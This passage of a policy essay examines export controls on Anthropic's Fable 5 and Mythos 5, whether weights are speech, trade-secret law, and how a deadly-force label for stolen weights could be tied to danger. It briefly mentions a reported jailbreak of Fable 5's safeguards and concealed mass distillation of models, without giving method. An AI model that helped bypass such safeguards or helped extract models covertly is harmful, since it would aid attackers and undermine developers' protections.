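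Anthropic later published its retests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight named models, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic's own product was at stake, but anyone with the Amazon report could have repeated the tests.

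Pressure on the department grew over the following days. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, set out in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked for the restrictions to end.

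The department eased the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that it had evaluated "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could then provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations and their foreign employees, and let its own foreign employees use the model. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

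Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

A thief would have gained as much from the weights on June 30 as on June 12, because the new classifier wouldn't protect a stolen copy. The two products also shared one underlying model, so it would have made little difference which one a thief took. The government was responding to a weakness in the safeguards, but a legal class for stolen weights would have to be defined without regard to safeguards.

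### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public notice. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In this one, it cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

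Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both a poor match. The military-intelligence rule concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians, whatever they used the models for. The letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

A more basic problem is that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country only if somebody releases the technology. A customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release.

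The department could answer that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. Engineers can sometimes do that with much labor, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code. The possibility of distillation therefore probably shouldn't make a model's answers a controlled release either.

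The government might have had a better argument for restricting the models' answers. Rozenshtein notes that export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for certain cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any dangerous answers.

Export law fits model weights much better than it fits access to a model. Weights are an identifiable file, and giving them to a foreigner is probably a release of technology. An order limited to the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, because the file stays under the developer's control. It would have applied mainly to foreign employees who work with the file directly. Rozenshtein warns that such an order might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and that a lasting rule would make it harder for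 American companies to hire foreign talent.

Even a sound export rule would only partly substitute for a designation, because it wouldn't stop an American from holding the weights or require a developer to secure them. A finding about military intelligence also doesn't establish that people would die. The Commerce Department has no standing export rule for closed models, since it rescinded its 2025 export category for weights.

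On June 23, Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control and emergency-powers statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). It also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The department lifted the controls a week later. There is no public sign that the court ruled on the order's legality, so whether using a model can count as an export remains open.

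### The argument for acting first

The order is easier to defend than its legal drafting suggests. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that a frontier model with both military and civilian uses is the sort of thing they exist to govern. A company that knew the model well and had a financial interest in Anthropic's success had warned officials. According to Sacks, officials had already asked for a voluntary fix. A wrongly suspended model can return in weeks, but nobody can undo an attack or take back an ability that a foreign laboratory has copied.

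Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two theories of control. Under the first, controls depend on how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, the government restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if rivals have it too. Hoefer takes the second seriously because a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late. The second is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do, and Hoefer expects agencies to lean toward it for that reason.

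That reasoning supports a short emergency pause better than it supports 18 days without a public explanation. Comparing the reported jailbreak with other models took much less work than a biology trial, and Anthropic said on the first evening that it had already checked some of them. If GPT-5.5 and a model anyone could download offered the same help, keeping Fable 5 switched off protected very little. The R Street Institute objected that the government put no similar controls on comparable models.

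The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Bypassing Fable 5's safeguards gave no new power to the trusted organizations already using Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Officials may have had another worry. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. If true, the report would have justified urgent action and been a much better reason for the order than the jailbreak.

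### Deciding on evidence that nobody else can see

Outsiders couldn't tell which of these concerns had led the government to act. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called the breadth of the order unprecedented and noted that the department had disclosed neither the order nor its reasons. It urged the department to say what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other models posed it too. Without answers, people speculated that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk in February. One court later struck down that label, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and another upheld it in a separate case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

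The House members had asked for much the same information, including the technical evaluations, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said at a July hearing that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The bureau had not sent the order to other departments for review, and Kessler said the law did not require it to.

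When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view of the safeguards can hardly have been the reason for the order if it already thought this on June 12, and if it reached that view afterward, the order came before the test.

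Some secrecy was reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak would have helped attackers and publishing intelligence about a foreign group might have exposed its source. Neither risk justifies withholding a written explanation from the developer, or keeping the evidence from a judge, who can examine secret material in private. The department could also have published the legal finding, the name of the official responsible and the conditions for lifting the order without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

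The consequences of the June order were mostly commercial, and the government could reverse them. A label that permitted deadly force would need much more openness. If a guard killed someone over a drive containing model weights, and the finding behind the label were as obscure as the one in the June letter, neither the person's family nor a court could tell whether the drive had been dangerous. At a minimum, somebody outside the agency would have to see the evidence before the designation took effect.

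### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing, so it matters for rules that would stop a developer from publishing its own weights or research. It has little bearing on the use of guards, because a thief has no free-speech right to take a drive from a data center.

The main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, to get permission before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held that the program's source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a new ruling. Other appeals courts have still treated source code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them upheld a ban on distributing a program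 that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights, unlike source code, are generally not protected speech. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert can't learn much from billions of numbers without running the model or using elaborate software to analyze it. The numbers mainly control what a machine does. Mark and Scher similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

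Some civil-liberties groups and academics disagree, and have warned that courts may treat limits on publishing weights as limits on scientific discussion. One could argue that weights resemble scientific data, which are also unreadable in raw form. Rozenshtein replies that people use weights mostly to run a model and seldom to describe anything. But he accepts that the government couldn't ban a video game just because its code is unreadable, and that a limit on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use a model. Most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights, but this exception could matter for open-weight models, which some people run on their own machines to avoid depending on a company.

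Secrecy for AI research would face a harder test. According to Mark and Scher, classifying research that private scientists want to publish would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought publishing the workings of a hydrogen bomb met a test of this kind. A paper on training models more cheaply probably wouldn't, because any harm would depend on what others later built with it and how they used it. The government would have a better case for withholding specific instructions for making a pathogen.

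### Could an agency act without Congress?

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also want clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a system for approving frontier models would need a new statute. A licensing rule for all frontier weights, built on export provisions that never mention AI models, would be an obvious target for a challenge under this doctrine.

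The Defense Department is in a stronger position with copies of the weights in its own custody, because it would be setting rules for its own guards and property. It couldn't use that authority to tell a private company who may hold the company's weights.

Officials can still achieve a lot without a statute by making cooperation the safer choice for companies. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the June 2 executive order was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. After hearing that, a company might reasonably give the government early access even if it doubted the bureau's legal authority. At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules that apply equally to everyone.

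Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. A frontier model's advantage is short-lived, so a rule that took a year to finish might arrive after open-weight models had caught up. Congress could address this by setting the test and the procedure in the statute and leaving only the choice of models to an agency. The agency could then act first and hold a hearing afterward, as under the FRONTIER Act.

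## Could the label be stretched to protect commercial value?

Yes, because the most dangerous weights are usually also among the most valuable, and their owner knows more than anyone else about both the danger and the value. The Defense Department's definition of inherently dangerous property covers only death and serious bodily harm, so commercial value alone can't qualify a model. But an official who lists one model because it could help kill people may then list others mainly because they are commercially valuable. This is easiest to notice with models that are either dangerous or valuable but not both.

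### Who would gain from the label

The skills that make a model commercially valuable are often useful to attackers too. A model that finds flaws in a customer's software can also help an attacker find them in a hospital's, and one that helps a drug company plan experiments may also help someone who wants to grow a virus. A list of the most dangerous models would therefore overlap heavily with a list of the most valuable ones, even if officials didn't consider commercial value when drawing it up.

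Developers also run most of the tests, and alarming results could benefit them. Government guards and inspectors would reduce their security costs. Harsher penalties would discourage employees from taking secrets to a rival. A licensing rule that cost every developer, say, $50 million a year would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but could shut out a start-up. A ban on releasing capable open-weight models would remove competitors that give their weights away.

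The label would also have drawbacks for developers. Anthropic had to switch off two products in June 2026 after the Commerce Department restricted them, so companies have reason to worry when officials think their models are dangerous. A developer would benefit most from a rule that punished thieves and burdened rivals but left its own sales alone. If a developer proposes such a rule, officials should check the evidence of danger especially carefully.

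### Openings in the present definition

The Defense Department's list of examples is open-ended, and an on-scene commander decides what else counts as inherently dangerous property. That makes sense for munitions, because a commander may find a weapon that isn't on the list. With model weights, the commander would probably depend on the developer to explain what the model can do. The commander could also expect blame if somebody stole a model that hadn't been designated, but probably not for designating a harmless one. Local decisions of this kind once gave a liquor store's supply room special protection on an Air Force base.

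The word "unauthorized" could also let developers stretch the label. Licensing law determines who may hold plutonium, but the developer's contracts mostly determine who may hold model weights. A university that kept a copy after its agreement ended would be an unauthorized holder, and a developer could make other holders unauthorized by changing its terms. A breach of contract wouldn't be enough to meet the definition, which also requires a threat to life, but a company shouldn't be able to decide whether either requirement is met.

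An official who wanted to use the label to protect a model's commercial value would have to connect its theft to bodily harm. The obvious argument is that the theft would help a foreign rival catch up, the United States would lose its technological lead, and more American soldiers would die in a later war. Each step is possible, but the same argument would cover designs for jet engines and computer chips, and none of the deaths would be imminent. The definition of a class for weights should explicitly exclude the loss of a commercial or technological lead.

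### What trade-secret law does instead

Federal law already protects valuable AI secrets. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Economic value is part of this test but is irrelevant to whether property is inherently dangerous. Stealing a trade secret is a crime, and it becomes the more serious crime of economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Guards have no special permission to shoot someone for committing either crime.

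The recent prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how this works for AI. Prosecutors said Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he took thousands of pages of confidential information, which prosecutors said covered the hardware and software Google's data centers use to train large AI models. In January 2026, a jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

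On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Ding had founded a company in China and applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government, and prosecutors said his documents indicated plans to copy Google's system for China's needs, according to Business Today (2026). Chhabria still found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit that government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

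Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, while Ding was appealing his conviction, the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

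The secrets were valuable, but they concerned the systems used to train models, and nobody could have used them directly to hurt people. Seven months after the jury's verdict, a judge ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved the most serious charge. If a guard had shot Ding because he seemed to be working for China, that ruling would have come too late.

After the verdict, US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to protect American intellectual capital from foreign interests seeking an "unfair competitive advantage while putting our national security at risk" (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*). A prosecutor can reasonably mention commercial and security harms together in a press statement, but an official who designates weights as dangerous should have to prove the threat to life separately.

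Judges can also punish some thefts of secrets more severely than others. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, among other things, pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets. He received 46 months, almost four times Ding's sentence, according to the US Department of Justice. Two sentences from different judges are weak evidence of a pattern, but they show that courts can give a longer sentence without a new class of property.

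Trade-secret law leaves a gap, however. An old model that could help someone make a virus might have no economic value, so stealing it might not be trade-secret theft. Congress could fill the gap by making it a separate crime to steal weights that a public body has found dangerous, whatever their economic value.

### A test with four kinds of model

The table shows how a label based on danger should treat models that differ in danger and price.

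| | Dangerous if stolen | Harmless if stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable | **Cover:** a new model that helps with a biological attack far more than any free model does | **Leave out:** a popular model for legal work or customer service, with no lethal ability |
| Worthless | **Cover:** an old model no longer on sale, or a narrow biological one, with a lethal ability that no free model matches | **Leave out:** an obsolete chatbot |

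A label based on price and a label based on danger would both cover the new biological model and exclude the obsolete chatbot, so those two cases can't show which basis is being used. If a designation covers the harmless legal model, or omits the dangerous model that nobody would buy, it is based on price.

The Defense Department's current examples pass this test. Hand grenades are cheap and smallpox virus has no lawful market, but both qualify as inherently dangerous property. The list doesn't include jet engines, which can cost millions of dollars.

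Some definitions used for AI do worse. A class restricted to "frontier" models excludes most old and narrow ones by definition. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations also excludes most of them, and it roughly tracks how much a model cost to make, because computing power is a major expense for developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order partly avoided the problem by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

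A pattern of decisions would be stronger evidence that officials were protecting commerce than one wrong decision, which might only mean that they had misread a test or never heard of an obscure biological model. An auditor could take models with similar results on the same dangerous tasks, exclude any whose weights were already public, and compare how the agency treated the lucrative and the commercially worthless ones. If the agency had listed eight of ten lucrative models but only two of ten worthless ones, commercial value would be a likely explanation.

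### When commercial and security harms overlap

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were copying American frontier models' abilities through distillation on an industrial scale. They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly used pools of accounts and resellers to avoid detection while extracting billions of tokens.

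Some of the abilities they sought, such as software engineering and acting as an agent, could help an attacker, but others, such as legal work and customer service, are valuable and pose little danger to life. The agencies described the whole effort as "threatening U.S. technological leadership", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Just Security separates the harm to American companies from the government's own interest in keeping these abilities away from China's military and intelligence services. The government's interest is a real security concern, but it doesn't show that copying a customer-service skill endangers anyone's life.

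It is also hard to say when distillation becomes theft. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that the technique is "not inherently nefarious" and that Google uses it to make cheaper versions of its own models. The agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its scale, its concealment and the breach of developers' terms of use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that frontier developers themselves face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work.

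Distillation doesn't take the weights, so a class limited to weights wouldn't cover it. Officials might be tempted to widen the class to include a model's "capabilities", especially after calling distillation a security threat. Ordinary answers to customers could then count as dangerous property, and the label would mainly protect developers from competition.

### A security label as a threat

Officials can also use a label against a company. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts a February 24 meeting at which Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might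 instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide the models.

Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. In the August 27 order, the California court ruled the designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court accepted that the department could have chosen another supplier.

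A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the statute to cover a supplier that might manipulate a product so that it failed to meet the department's needs, even if the supplier meant well. Anthropic had no remote switch, but the majority thought the department could reasonably worry about how the company shaped each new version through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

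In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two rulings are compatible because the statutes define the risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition.

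The designation hurt Anthropic and had nothing to do with theft, so officials weren't using it to protect commercial value. But Hegseth threatened the company with two nearly opposite security labels in one contract negotiation. If the law on dangerous weights were equally flexible, an official could offer a designation to a cooperative developer or threaten an uncooperative one with it.

Secrecy labels have often spread without any dispute of this kind. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that security rules encouraged agencies to classify too much, because officials risked punishment for sharing information and gained little from sharing it. Congress cited that conclusion in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. A commander deciding whether to list a drive of model weights would have much the same incentives.

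### The case that companies protect weights too little

Governments shouldn't leave security to the developers out of worry about commercial favoritism. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Level 3 isn't meant to stop a skilled team working for a government.

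Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, but Anthropic's own risk report from August largely supports the criticism. The company wrote that sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its safeguards, and that no frontier developer was secure enough against them. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Breaking into a company's systems doesn't necessarily give an attacker its weights, but it is worrying that such a small team could break in.

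A developer may spend too little on security because other people would suffer most of the harm from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security upgrade costs $500 million and reduces the chance of a theft from 10 to 5 percent. A theft would cost the developer $4 billion and everyone else $16 billion.

- expected saving for the developer: 0.05 × $4 billion = $200 million
- expected saving for everyone else: 0.05 × $16 billion = $800 million
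- total expected saving: $1 billion

The upgrade is worth twice what it costs, but a developer that considers only its own losses won't buy it. If the model were valuable but harmless, the $800 million would disappear, the upgrade would cost more than it saved, and the government would have no reason to require it. The argument for public involvement therefore depends on the danger to other people, and the label should too.

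Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on security doesn't match their warnings about risk. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it. That is a good argument for mandatory standards and inspections, but a weaker one for spending public money on a developer's security. Nuclear power companies pay for their own guards, and AI developers could do the same. The government might also share intelligence about attackers that no company can stop alone.

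### Limits that would keep the label tied to danger

Published criteria should let officials count only the deaths and serious injuries that a theft could soon cause, beyond what free models already make possible. The criteria should exclude revenue, development cost and any lost lead over rivals. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, is a precedent, since it forbids officials to classify information in order to "restrain competition". Such bans are hard to enforce because officials can usually give an acceptable reason in place of their real one. The agency should therefore include the comparison with free models in its published reasons for each designation.

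The most important limit is probably an independent decision-maker, because every other limit depends on knowing how dangerous a model is. The Defense Department buys AI models and the Commerce Department promotes American business, so both have interests besides safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so in 1974 Congress broke it up and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI agency would need to run its own tests and choose which models to test, including ones whose developers hadn't asked for protection. It would probably have to hire some experts from the developers, so it would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

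Court review works only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic challenged its supply-chain designation because it was losing business, but a developer that profits from a designation has no reason to sue. Rivals, researchers and others whom the designation restricts should be able to challenge it. The court may also need a lawyer to argue against the designation. The court that approves secret intelligence surveillance can already appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties. Judges should examine the evidence for each model themselves, since the appeals court in Anthropic's case let the department exclude the company without what it called a "granular inquiry" into each use.

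It would also help if the label expired automatically and could be renewed only after a retest. But renewal could be worth money to the owner, giving it an incentive to produce alarming results as the deadline approached. The agency should therefore run the retest itself and treat the owner's results only as a reason to look more closely.

Dangerous models that earn nothing would be hard to cover, because their owners have little financial reason to guard them, and some might be universities or small companies that couldn't afford strong security. The government could pay for secure storage, or let owners comply by deleting every copy. Paying for storage would be a better use of public money than guarding a profitable company's product, because nobody else has much reason to pay for it.

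Permission to use deadly force should require a decision separate from the label, as it does for nuclear material. Most of the commercial benefit to developers would come from harsher penalties, public help and barriers to rivals, none of which requires deadly force. If a single designation covered all of these, a company that lobbied for a licensing rule could unintentionally expand the authority to kill. If the decisions were separate, favoritism in licensing could still cost rivals money, but it couldn't by itself put an intruder's life at risk.
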